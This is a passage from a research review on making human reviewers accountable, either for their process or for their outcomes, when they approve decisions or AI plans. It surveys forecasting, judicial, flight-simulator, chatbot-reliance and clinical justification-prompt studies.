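| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The difference in accuracy between outcome and process accountability was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. On two-answer questions, a forecaster who always put 59% on the answer that turned out to be right would score 0.330, and one who always put 63% on it would score 0.277. The hybrid group beat the process group by 0.15 standard deviations. When the researchers scored forecasters individually, the hybrid and outcome groups did about equally well, and the process group was only slightly worse. On a second measure of accuracy, the individual difference between process and outcome was not statistically significant.

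A separate group with no accountability did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for the outcome-accountable forecasters in that comparison. Accountability may not explain the whole gap. The researchers warn that the participants were not well matched, because they had not randomly assigned people to the group without accountability. That group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably didn't cause the gap, because outcome-accountable forecasters did as well without training as with it, but the lack of feedback may well have contributed.

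In Chang and colleagues' study, individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups did about equally well on early questions, and the outcome group did better on later ones. The researchers had expected process accountability to help at first, before forecasters had time to learn from results. They think that people who answer for results are freer to drop standard advice when it stops working, while people who answer for their process keep following it.

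The advice itself may not have been at fault. In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the course more were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use it, came last. Some of the behaviour in the process score may have gone with accuracy because good forecasters behave that way anyway. Forecasters who read widely tend to include links, for example, but rewarding links doesn't make anyone read widely. (Forecasters knew only roughly how the score worked and never saw the formula, which should have limited deliberate gaming.) The same problem could easily arise at a company that rewards reviewers for long justifications because its best reviewers happen to write them.

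Process accountability did better at spreading knowledge. Raters who read a justification from the process group were roughly a quarter more likely to change their forecast than those who read one from the outcome group, and about 85% of all changes were improvements. The average improvement was the same whichever group had written the justification, so the benefit of process accountability came from persuading more people. That benefit depended on the advice being mostly good. A persuasive justification for a bad plan would presumably persuade more people as well.

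### What the pooled evidence shows

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven published articles, with 1,080 participants in total. On average, performance was almost the same under both kinds of accountability. It was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 in favour of outcome accountability to 0.03 in favour of process accountability.

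The results behind this average varied widely. By a standard measure, 96% of the variation between the experiments was due to something other than chance, so Sharon and colleagues divided them by task complexity. Outcome accountability was ahead by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments with complex tasks, while process accountability was ahead by 0.96 in the three with simple tasks. The researchers suggest that examining your own reasoning takes mental effort, and that a complex task leaves people with little to spare.

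This fits the tournament results well and those of de Langhe and colleagues roughly, but the division by task complexity deserves less confidence than the figures suggest. Most of the variation within each group of experiments remained unexplained. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the tasks' complexity, and a one-point difference on their scale could move an experiment from one group to the other. They rated coming up with ideas for a new product as the simplest task and put the phone task among the complex ones, although de Langhe and colleagues describe its additive version as relatively simple.

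The confidence intervals are also too narrow. The one around the overall average is about as wide as one from a single experiment with 1,080 people, so it doesn't reflect how much the experiments disagree. The analysis leaves out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's work because their article didn't report the figures needed for the calculation. None of the experiments involved health professionals, although Sharon and colleagues recommend outcome accountability for nurses in intensive care. At most, the analysis shows that neither kind of accountability is better everywhere, and that which one is better probably depends a lot on the task.

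### Judges who write before deciding

People who review plans at work are often trained professionals who are required to write something down. The closest parallel among these experiments is Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, which studied serving Chinese judges. Some judges saw material designed to give them negative feelings towards a defendant, which should not have influenced their ruling. Some had to write their reasons before deciding the case, while others decided straight away. Each judge took part in only one condition, so none could compare the versions and guess the purpose.

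The material had significantly less effect on the judges who wrote their reasons first. This result is more encouraging than Hoffmann's, and the difference has at least two plausible explanations. Liu's judges wrote before they decided, whereas the people estimating toxicity had already given their figure. The judges could also recognise their distraction as improper once they tried to put it into words. "I disliked the defendant" isn't a legal reason, and having to write legal reasons may have reminded them of that. Someone estimating toxicity, however, could write a sentence about antennae without noticing that they had given antennae too much weight.

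Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, distinguish two ways in which giving reasons might discipline judges, through the act of writing and through the greater accountability of leaving a written record. Liu's second study suggests a third, because making judges wait and deliberate before deciding reduced the bias in much the same way. Some of the benefit of writing may therefore come from slowing down. If so, an organisation could get that part with less effort by requiring a pause, though a pause leaves no record for anyone to check later.

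In a third study, Liu found that the bias grew stronger when judges left the writing to somebody else, as many do with law clerks. This suggests a risk for any organisation where a senior person makes the decision and an assistant, human or AI, writes the reasons.

People can still make biased decisions when they write reasons. In later experiments with Chinese judges, Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges may use a range of legal techniques to rationalise decisions that improper influences had affected. They also observe that such judges rarely reveal their real reasoning in their opinions. This is bolstering by people with years of practice at it, and someone who read only the finished opinion might find the argument respectable.

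### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the experiments made different comparisons. Process accountability worked better than outcome accountability in de Langhe's studies, but it did not improve accuracy over no requirement in Hoffmann's. These results would be consistent if outcome accountability were harmful in short laboratory tasks.

Outcome accountability seems most likely to have helped in the tournament because forecasters had time and feedback. People who answer for results try different methods. In a single session, they have little chance to find out which ones work, so most of these attempts only add noise to their judgments. Over ten months and dozens of scored questions, forecasters can keep the methods that work and drop the rest. The same tendency to experiment could therefore make judgment worse at first but better over several months. No experiment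 has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the fact that the outcome group's lead grew during the season.

How much people can learn from results also depends on how much luck is involved. A few results would be enough to learn from if only skill determined them, but learning from results determined only by luck would mislead people. Chang and colleagues place their questions between these extremes, with moderate uncertainty, and note that the tournament gave people unusually clear and frequent feedback. They leave open whether outcome accountability would work as well where people have fewer chances to learn.

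The other important factor is how well people know the right way to decide. Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work best where standard practice reliably produces good results. They add that these tasks are also the easiest to automate, since a procedure clear enough to hold people to is often clear enough to program. In plan review, software could check whether a backup exists and whether a test has passed. The human reviewer would then tend to be left with judgments that have no reliable procedure, where process accountability has the weakest record.

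### Which kind suits plan approval

Most people who approve AI plans will never get feedback like the forecasters did, so the forecasting results may not support outcome accountability for them. Serious failures are rare, at least in organisations that survive, and rare failures provide very little evidence about an individual reviewer.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 100 plans a year, and 1% of the better reviewer's approvals cause an incident, compared with 2% of the other's. The better reviewer will still end the year with more incidents about 18% of the time, and the two will tie another 21% of the time. Telling them apart reliably by the usual statistical standards would take around 2,300 approvals from each, or 23 years of work. If the company disciplines whoever had the most incidents, it will sometimes punish the wrong person, and the others will learn mainly that approving plans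 is risky.

Outcomes can also arrive too late. A plan for storing medical records might work well for three years and then turn out to have made some of them impossible to recover. By then the reviewer may have changed jobs, and will have approved many other plans without knowing about the problem. Someone will also have to work out whether the fault lay in the plan, in how the AI system carried it out, or in a later event that nobody could have foreseen. In the tournament, every question had a definite answer and every forecast belonged to a particular person. Forecasters were also scored when they said that something wouldn't happen, whereas a reviewer who rejects a plan usually never learns whether it would have worked.

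Some direct evidence supports process accountability in decisions like these. Van Rinsum's *How to improve project funding decisions* (2020) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which a focus on process led to better funding decisions than a focus on outcomes, and more often to the best one available. Choosing a project to fund is much closer to approving a plan than guessing a phone's popularity is. But an experiment can score decisions this way only if someone has defined the best choice beforehand, and real plans seldom have a predefined best choice.

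The choice between process and outcome accountability should therefore depend on how soon and how clearly results come back. A team that approves hundreds of small, reversible software changes a week, most of which pass or fail within an hour, is in much the same position as the forecasters, so outcome or hybrid accountability could work well. A committee that approves six large, irreversible plans a year can't learn much from its own results, so it has to rely mainly on process accountability, despite its weaknesses.

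Organisations can also give reviewers better outcomes to learn from by mixing plans with known flaws, and plans known to be sound, in with the real ones. Including sound plans prevents reviewers from scoring well by rejecting everything. Each reviewer then gets quick, unambiguous feedback on their own judgments. The planted flaws have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will only get better at finding planted flaws.

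Another way is to have reviewers include short-term forecasts in their reasons. A reviewer might write that the transfer has a 90% chance of finishing by Sunday night without anyone having to restore the old system. On Monday the company can give that forecast a Brier score. One result proves little, but if a reviewer makes three forecasts for each plan, the company will have 300 results to judge by after 100 plans, instead of one or two incidents. These forecasts measure how well the reviewer understands the plan, but they can't replace a judgment about a disaster that might happen only once in ten years.

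Scores like these would make up the outcome half of a hybrid system. The process half could follow the tournament, where the people who rated the justifications didn't see who had written them or what probability the writer had given. An auditor could grade a reviewer's reasons without knowing who the reviewer was or how the plan turned out, which would make it harder to mistake a lucky approval for a well-reasoned one.

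Chang and colleagues weighted the two halves equally throughout the tournament, so it doesn't show how much weight each should get. They suggest that the right balance depends on the people, the task and how reliably good process leads to good results. For plan approval, it should also depend on how many results there are. A company with two incidents a year has little reason to base half of anyone's score on them, but it could reasonably base half on 300 forecasts or a few dozen planted plans.

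## Accountability for following automated advice: the flight-simulator studies

People who share a task with colleagues often feel less responsible for the result, and the same can happen when they share it with a machine. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre, thought this might explain some automation bias. If so, making people answer for their decisions should reduce the bias. Their research group tested the idea with a simple flight simulator that students could learn in about ten minutes.

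### The simulator task

Each participant watched a screen divided into four parts. In one, they used a joystick to keep a circle lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. Another showed an aircraft crossing a map, and participants had to press a button each time it passed a marked point. The third showed gauges, and participants had to press a button whenever one moved into a red zone. The fourth was for an automated aid that reported these events and gave instructions for responding to them.

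In Skitka's baseline study, 80 students each flew eight flights in a little over an hour, and half of the students had the aid. Everyone faced the same 100 events, and the aid was right about 88. It failed to mention six, so a participant who relied on it would make an omission error. It gave the wrong instruction for another six, so a participant who obeyed it would make a commission error. The researchers had told participants that the aid could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

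On average, students without the aid missed 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with the aid missed 2.44. Those with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen. Only one of them obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, dealing correctly with 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those who didn't. But someone who relied only on the aid would have scored 88, so the students barely improved on it, even though they had perfect instruments for catching its mistakes.

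Participants thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions did follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Commission errors were more strongly correlated, at 0.66, with participants agreeing that the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". This is some evidence that accountability could help, but participants answered the question after the flights. Having just followed the aid's instructions, they may well have said that it took over the responsibility even if they hadn't felt that way during the flights.

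### A second crew member and a reminder to verify

In another experiment, Skitka tested some simpler remedies than accountability. She had 144 students fly either alone or in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring events, although the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems to solve. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some participants heard that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

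Neither the second crew member nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference to either kind of error. Participants who learned about the errors obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given the ordinary training. Participants who heard only that they must verify obeyed 3.31, which was not reliably better than the ordinary training. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

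One likely reason for the difference is that a commission error happens at a definite moment. An instruction appears, and the person can remember the lesson and look at the gauge. When the aid misses something, the person gets no such reminder. Written reasons for approving an AI plan may have the same limitation. A reviewer who has to justify a step will probably look at it, but nobody writes a justification for a step that isn't in the plan. If a plan to move a database never mentions testing the backup, the form would need a question about missing steps to prompt the reviewer to look for it.

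Approval procedures often include a second signature and a box marked "I have verified this", which closely resemble the two measures that failed in the simulator. The simulator pairs sat together and watched the same aid, but a second reviewer at work could still be useful by examining the plan separately, without knowing what the first had concluded.

### Accountability for students and for pilots

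Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published their main experiment on accountability in 2000. *Check the box!* (2023), a later study of hiring decisions, recounts that automation bias fell when participants knew beforehand that they would be accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants also checked the aid against other information more often. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, credits accountability with reducing both omission and commission errors. The drop in omission errors is more impressive because training, reminders and a second person had all failed to produce it. People who expect to answer for the whole flight have a reason to keep checking the gauges when the aid gives no alert.

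Both of these instructions covered the events that the aid could get wrong. That probably matters, because someone accountable only for keeping the circle on target would have had a reason to watch the circle more and the gauges less. Similarly, a company that holds its reviewers accountable for how fast they clear the queue could easily make automation bias worse.

Wilkins raises two doubts about applying such results at work. In the earlier experiments, a researcher was present as an authority figure, and people tend to comply more when one is nearby. Most reviewers work without anybody watching. It was also unclear how long the effect lasts, because most of the experiments were short. (The forecasting tournament suggests that outcome accountability can work for months, but its forecasters received regular scores.)

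To test accountability without an authority figure, Wilkins had 40 people play a computer simulation with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins considers the result inconclusive. The comparison is also a bit unfair, since people who think nobody is recording the game may not try very hard.

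The results for professionals were less encouraging. In a study published in 1998, the same NASA group asked experienced pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show flight information on computer screens, to fly airline-style scenarios. Making these pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers analysed the data further, however, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, had also reported their results in terms of people who perceived themselves as accountable.

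This second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could choose which pilots received an accountability instruction but not which pilots felt accountable. Suppose ten careful pilots make one error each and ten less careful pilots make three each. Eight of the careful pilots say they feel accountable, but only two of the others do. The pilots who feel accountable will then average 1.4 errors and the rest 2.6, even if temperament alone causes the difference.

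Checking the automation could also have led pilots to describe themselves as accountable, rather than the reverse. The researchers found the pattern in a post hoc analysis, which they had not planned as the main test. Such analyses are more likely to turn up patterns that are due to chance.

The instruction itself may have failed because professional pilots already feel about as accountable as they are going to. They answer to an airline, a regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter who asks them to explain themselves may add little. If that is right, doctors and loan officers who review AI recommendations may respond more like the pilots than like students. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that the instruction had no effect, and the study can't establish whether this explanation is correct.

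When the pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they tended to "remember" seeing evidence that they would have expected but that had not been there. A reviewer who writes reasons after approving a plan could likewise misremember that a test passed, because tests like it normally pass, and sincerely record that it did. Readers would not notice the error unless they checked the test log. It is probably safer for reviewers to note or attach the evidence while they are looking at it.

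### Responsibility for a hiring decision

*Check the box!* studied the question in an experiment on hiring rather than flying. The 93 participants, nearly all of them students, acted as human resources staff. They used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for a job, and they had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Then they did the same for a second job.

The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants received high ratings despite lacking an essential qualification, and one received a low rating because the system did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

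One group received only basic information about the dashboard. Another also read that similar systems had made errors, so it was essential to check all the relevant information. The responsibility group read instead that European data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment and that they were responsible for the decision. They also expected questions about their reasons afterwards, so this was accountability as well as responsibility. (In the end, nobody asked them to justify anything.)

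| Instruction | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

The responsibility instruction made no significant difference to how much people checked or how well they chose. Those who received it had apparently taken it in, because they were more likely than the other groups to say they had checked the ratings out of a sense of responsibility. Their recorded clicks and reading times don't support this. An organisation that only asks its reviewers whether they feel responsible could therefore be misled about how much they check.

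The warning about errors led people to check more on some measures, but not to make better choices. They still rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic information did. Brown's advertising staff likewise became more confident but not more accurate.

Checking did seem to help. Participants who opened more of the detailed pages chose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. Diligent people may choose better for other reasons, but nobody could find the planted errors without opening the pages. The instruction probably failed because it didn't get people to check.

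*Check the box!* offers two explanations for this. The first is that accountability helps when people must answer for their process, whereas this instruction made them responsible for the outcome. This explanation fits only partly, because participants also expected questions about their reasoning. The second is that people in any experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the comparison group may have felt responsible too.

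The experiment was also too small, and its task too easy, to settle the matter. All three groups averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large difference between two groups, of around 0.7 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gave no sign that a paragraph citing the law and telling people they are responsible has much effect, and many organisations would write something similar.

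### Payment and feedback with an AI assistant

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three more recent experiments, with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven puzzles of a type that has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

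Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer about four times in five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which is close to what this report calls shallow approval.

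Their third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had been correct. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the payments and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers that they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of its correct answers that they accepted from 87.6% to 92.2%.

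Since both figures improved, people had not simply become more suspicious. On the *d′* measure of discernment, treating a rejected wrong answer as a flaw caught, they went from about 0.3 to about 1.2. (This is a rough figure, because it pools people and puzzles and covers only the cases where people chose to consult the chatbot.)

Such an improvement is not automatic. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how to present AI advice, found that richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of these overrides rejected correct advice.

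Payment and feedback together can improve discernment, but Shaw and Nave gave both to the same people, so how much each contributed is unknown. Money may have made participants try harder, and feedback would have shown them that the chatbot was often wrong. On a puzzle without the chatbot, participants given payment and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. Much of the gain may therefore have come from solving the puzzles themselves rather than from examining the chatbot's answers more critically. Working out the answer independently would help a reviewer who could have written the plan, but not one who doesn't understand it.

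Even with these advantages, people accepted most of the wrong answers they received. The conditions also favored participants, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time and they found out about their mistakes within seconds. Few people who review real plans see so many errors or hear about them so soon. The findings are significant for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) says, but they are mainly evidence about rewards and quick feedback. Participants didn't have to justify their answers to anyone, so the experiment provides no direct support for written reasons.

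### A trial of who answers for the AI's errors

A trial now under way, due to finish in December 2027, should provide more direct evidence about accountability. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, registered two experiments at the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, each with about 400 planned participants.

Participants forecast demand for products from two numerical features. In the first experiment, one of five groups works without AI. The other four make an initial forecast, see the AI's forecast and then give a final one. The researchers vary what these participants learn about the AI's development and reliability. They also make either the participant or a separate analytics team, which monitors and corrects the AI, responsible for its errors. Comparing these two conditions should show whether people follow advice less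 carefully when somebody else will take the blame.

The main measure is the weight people put on the advice:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (AI forecast − initial forecast)

If someone first forecasts 100 sales, sees that the AI forecasts 200 and settles on 150, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the AI, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its forecast.

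The weight measures how much participants rely on the AI's advice, but not whether they can tell good advice from bad. In the example, moving to 150 was a good decision if the true figure is 190 and a bad one if it is 110, but the weight is 0.5 in both cases. The researchers will also measure how far each final forecast is from the true demand, which is a better measure of whether accountability helps. Participants can also earn a bonus for accurate forecasts, so even those who aren't responsible for the AI's errors have some reason to be careful. As in Hoffmann's experiments, this could make any effect of accountability harder to see.

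The second experiment may be more useful to anyone designing an approval process, because it divides accountability into liability (who bears the blame), auditability (whether anyone monitors performance) and contestability (whether users can challenge the AI's output). Organisations tend to adopt all three together. A company might name a responsible reviewer, sample that reviewer's decisions and provide a button for objections, but it then can't tell which of these is having an effect. If monitoring turns out to matter much more than blame, the company would do better to spend money on auditors than on stronger wording about responsibility.

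## Doctors asked to type a reason: antibiotic prescriptions and drug-safety alerts

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or volunteers, and their wrong answers harmed nobody. Prescribing software has also required working doctors to justify prescriptions for real patients. The results range from a large fall in unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions to thousands of meaningless typed reasons such as "CCCC".

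The antibiotic research dealt with colds, bronchitis and similar infections. Viruses, which antibiotics don't work against, cause the vast majority of them. An unnecessary antibiotic exposes the patient to side effects and helps resistant bacteria spread. Educating doctors or sending them feedback had usually cut prescribing by only about 10%, according to Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*. They suspected that many doctors already knew the guidelines, in which case more information wouldn't help. So they designed three interventions that relied on doctors' habits and concern for their reputation. One was a justification requirement, which they called "accountable justification".

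### The antibiotic prompt

The prompt appeared in the electronic record while the doctor was writing the prescription:

1. The doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, such as a common cold, acute bronchitis or influenza.
2. An alert appears with a short summary of the guideline for that diagnosis.
3. A doctor who still wants to prescribe ticks a box and types a reason into an empty field. There is no menu of ready-made reasons.
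4. The alert explains that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can see it.
5. If the doctor leaves the field empty, the record will read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given".
6. If the doctor cancels the order, they don't have to give a reason and no such line appears.

Doctors could always go ahead with the prescription. The software also skipped the alert for patients with certain chronic conditions, such as heart failure, because the guidelines might not apply to them, so doctors rarely had to justify an obviously reasonable exception.

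The requirement could encourage pre-emptive self-criticism even though the alert appeared only after the doctor had chosen the antibiotic. All the doctors had taken an online course that described any prompts they would see, so they knew about the requirement before they met the patient. They also knew what a reader of the record was likely to think, because the guideline was on the screen. Tetlock's research suggests that people who know their audience's views tend to agree with them instead of thinking harder. For a cold, following the guideline is nearly always the right decision anyway.

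### What happened to prescribing

Daniella Meeker and colleagues reported the main trial in 2016. They had randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the interventions for 18 months. "Suggested alternatives" showed doctors a list of other treatments. "Peer comparison" sent doctors regular e-mails about their own prescribing, and the e-mails to anyone outside the best 10% had the subject line "You are not a top performer."

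The table shows the share of visits for colds, bronchitis and flu at which doctors prescribed an antibiotic. The last column adjusts for earlier trends and for overlap between the interventions, since some practices received several.

| Practices | Start | Month 18 | Adjusted difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
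| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

The justification prompt reduced antibiotic prescribing by about 7 percentage points. Prescribing fell by 18 points in the practices with the prompt, but it also fell by 11 points in the control practices, where doctors had taken the course and knew they were in a study. The effect of the prompt was still large. If prescribing in the practices with the prompt had fallen only as much as in the control practices, their doctors would have prescribed antibiotics at about 12 visits in 100 by the end, instead of 5.

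A smaller pilot had found no such effect. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) reports a year-long trial of the same three interventions with 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% across the whole group, but doctors who had to justify their prescriptions did no better than those who didn't (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference).

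However, the pilot can't show that the prompt was useless. Participants prescribed only 46 unnecessary antibiotics during the year, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have more than halved or more than doubled the odds of such a prescription. It also had very little room to reduce prescribing once everybody's rate had dropped to about 5%.

The rate fell in both groups of participants. Among ten physicians at the same clinic who had not joined the study, it fell less, from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues think the participants changed because they knew that researchers were watching their prescriptions. (The researchers also paid them up to $300 a month, and doctors who volunteer for such a study may be readier to change.) If being watched explains the drop, accountability worked in the pilot without written reasons, and adding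 a text box for half of the 28 clinicians made no visible difference because all of them were already being watched.

There was no sign in the pilot that doctors avoided the prompt by recording a different diagnosis, such as sinusitis instead of a cold. The share of visits with diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics even rose slightly, from 26.0% to 28.7%. Persell also checked whether patients were harmed by not getting antibiotics. He found eight visits, spread evenly across the groups, where a patient who didn't get an antibiotic might have benefited from one. None of these patients died or had a long hospital stay.

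Neither study provides much evidence on whether the prompt helped doctors judge who needed antibiotics. The main outcome covered only visits at which the guidelines advised against antibiotics, so a doctor who stopped prescribing them altogether would have had a perfect score. The pilot also tracked sinusitis and sore throats, for which an antibiotic is sometimes right. The prompt had no clear effect on prescribing for those conditions, and the researchers didn't separate the patients who needed the drug from those who didn't.

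### Tests and treatments for older patients

Some of the same researchers later tried the method on other kinds of unnecessary care. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 371 clinicians in 60 primary care practices. All the clinicians were offered a short course. In half the practices, they also saw alerts when they were about to do something that specialists in the care of older people advise against. The alerts described possible harms and what colleagues do, for example that most rarely test men over 75 for prostate cancer.

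For two of the three targets, doctors who went ahead also had to type a reason. It appeared in the patient's record under the heading "Testing Justification". If a doctor left the box empty, the record showed "No justification given". The table shows annual rates per 100 eligible patients before the alerts began and after 18 months.

| Target | Reason requested? | With alerts | Course only | Adjusted difference |
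|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer blood (PSA) tests, men 76 and over | Yes | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests with no specific reason on record, women 65 and over | Yes | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Overly aggressive diabetes treatment, patients 75 and over | No | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The effect was smallest where doctors weren't asked for a reason, but that may not be the only explanation, because the decisions also differ. A doctor can avoid an unnecessary test by doing nothing, whereas reducing a diabetes treatment means changing something that appears to be working. Reducing treatment also carries a risk. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, about 0.5 more per 100 went on to have very high levels in the practices with alerts.

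The figure for urine tests needs even more caution because it is the share of tested women whose records gave no specific reason for the test. Suppose that 100 women are tested and 34 of their records give no reason. If doctors add "frequent urination" to ten of those records, the rate falls to 24 per 100, even though just as many women were tested. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows better documentation but not necessarily less testing. Among all women of that age, the rate of one common urine test did fall, but only by 1.0 per 100, so some of the improvement was real, though much of it probably came from doctors recording more reasons. Any organisation that judges a justification requirement by its own records could also mistake better documentation for better decisions.

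The trial also can't show which part of the alerts mattered. Persell and colleagues mention a trial by Ho and colleagues in which similar alerts that stated the recommendations without asking for reasons had no significant effect. But they also mention a less rigorous study at a Veterans Affairs health system in Los Angeles, where a plain recommendation reduced PSA testing.

### After the prompts stopped

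Much of the benefit of making doctors justify antibiotic prescriptions disappeared after the prompt was removed, though some would have remained if writing reasons had taught them to think differently. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* gives the rates 12 months after the interventions ended. Unnecessary prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% among doctors who had previously had to justify it, while the control group's rate had fallen from 14% to 12%. Among doctors who had received peer comparison e-mails, it had risen only from 4.8% to 6.3%. They were the only group still doing better than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

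HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that, in the trial in older patients, PSA testing rose again in the year after the alerts stopped and the small difference in diabetes treatment disappeared. The improvement in urine testing lasted, possibly because doctors had got used to recording the patient's symptoms, which is an easier habit to keep than turning down a test.

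The researchers suggest leaving such alerts in place, or showing them less often so that doctors don't tire of them. The advice is reasonable, but nobody in these trials used the prompts for more than 18 months, so it is unclear whether doctors would still take them seriously after five years.

### What doctors typed

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* (2022) examines the reasons clinicians typed in three pilot studies in Chicago. The studies used the same kind of prompt for opioids, for risky combinations of drugs in older patients, and for the PSA and urine tests described above. Fifty clinicians typed 560 reasons, averaging 28.7 characters. "Acute pain, short course" is a fairly typical entry.

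Most reasons named a diagnosis or symptom ("anxiety"), added some context (the patient had tried other drugs, or would take this one only briefly), or mentioned a conversation with the patient. Their quality varied a lot. One doctor justified a PSA test as a way to rule out cancer that had spread, because the patient had bone pain and had refused to have an earlier high result investigated. Others wrote "discussed" or "benefits outweigh risk", or said they were covering for a colleague.

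Three physicians rated each reason for clinical appropriateness. They rated 65% "uncertain", and their first ratings differed enough that they had to discuss 70% of the entries. They saw only the typed reason, not the rest of the record, so many of these decisions may have been good. But somebody auditing reasons in bulk would be in much the same position, so reasons like these would do little to help them find careless decisions.

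Doctors typed a reason for 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the alerts about drug combinations and 21% of the alerts about tests. Some of the other alerts may have led doctors to cancel the order, which would be a success. Doctors may feel more exposed when they prescribe an opioid than when they order a urine test, whatever notice the screen shows about who can read their reasons.

Some entries described a symptom or an earlier cancer that made the test appropriate. The alert would not have appeared if the doctor had recorded that information in the right place. Reading the reasons can therefore also show designers where an alert is wrong, so they can stop showing it to doctors in those cases.

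### Opioid prompts, with and without the default line

Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, tested a justification prompt for opioids in 48 practices. The 22,616 patients had a new complaint such as back pain, joint pain or headache, and none had received an opioid in the previous year. In every practice, including the control group, ordering an opioid brought up a short guideline. In half of the practices, the doctor was also asked to type a reason that would be visible in the record. But the committees in charge of the record systems had asked the researchers not to add a line saying that no justification was given, so the record did not show when a doctor had left the box empty.

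Doctors prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group and 3.6% in the group with only the justification prompt. After adjustment, the odds ratio for the prompt was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 1.18, so the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect. The odds ratio for e-mails comparing doctors with their colleagues was lower, at 0.60, but the gap in prescribing existed before any doctor received an e-mail. Doctors may have prescribed fewer opioids because they expected the comparison, or the practices may have differed from the start.

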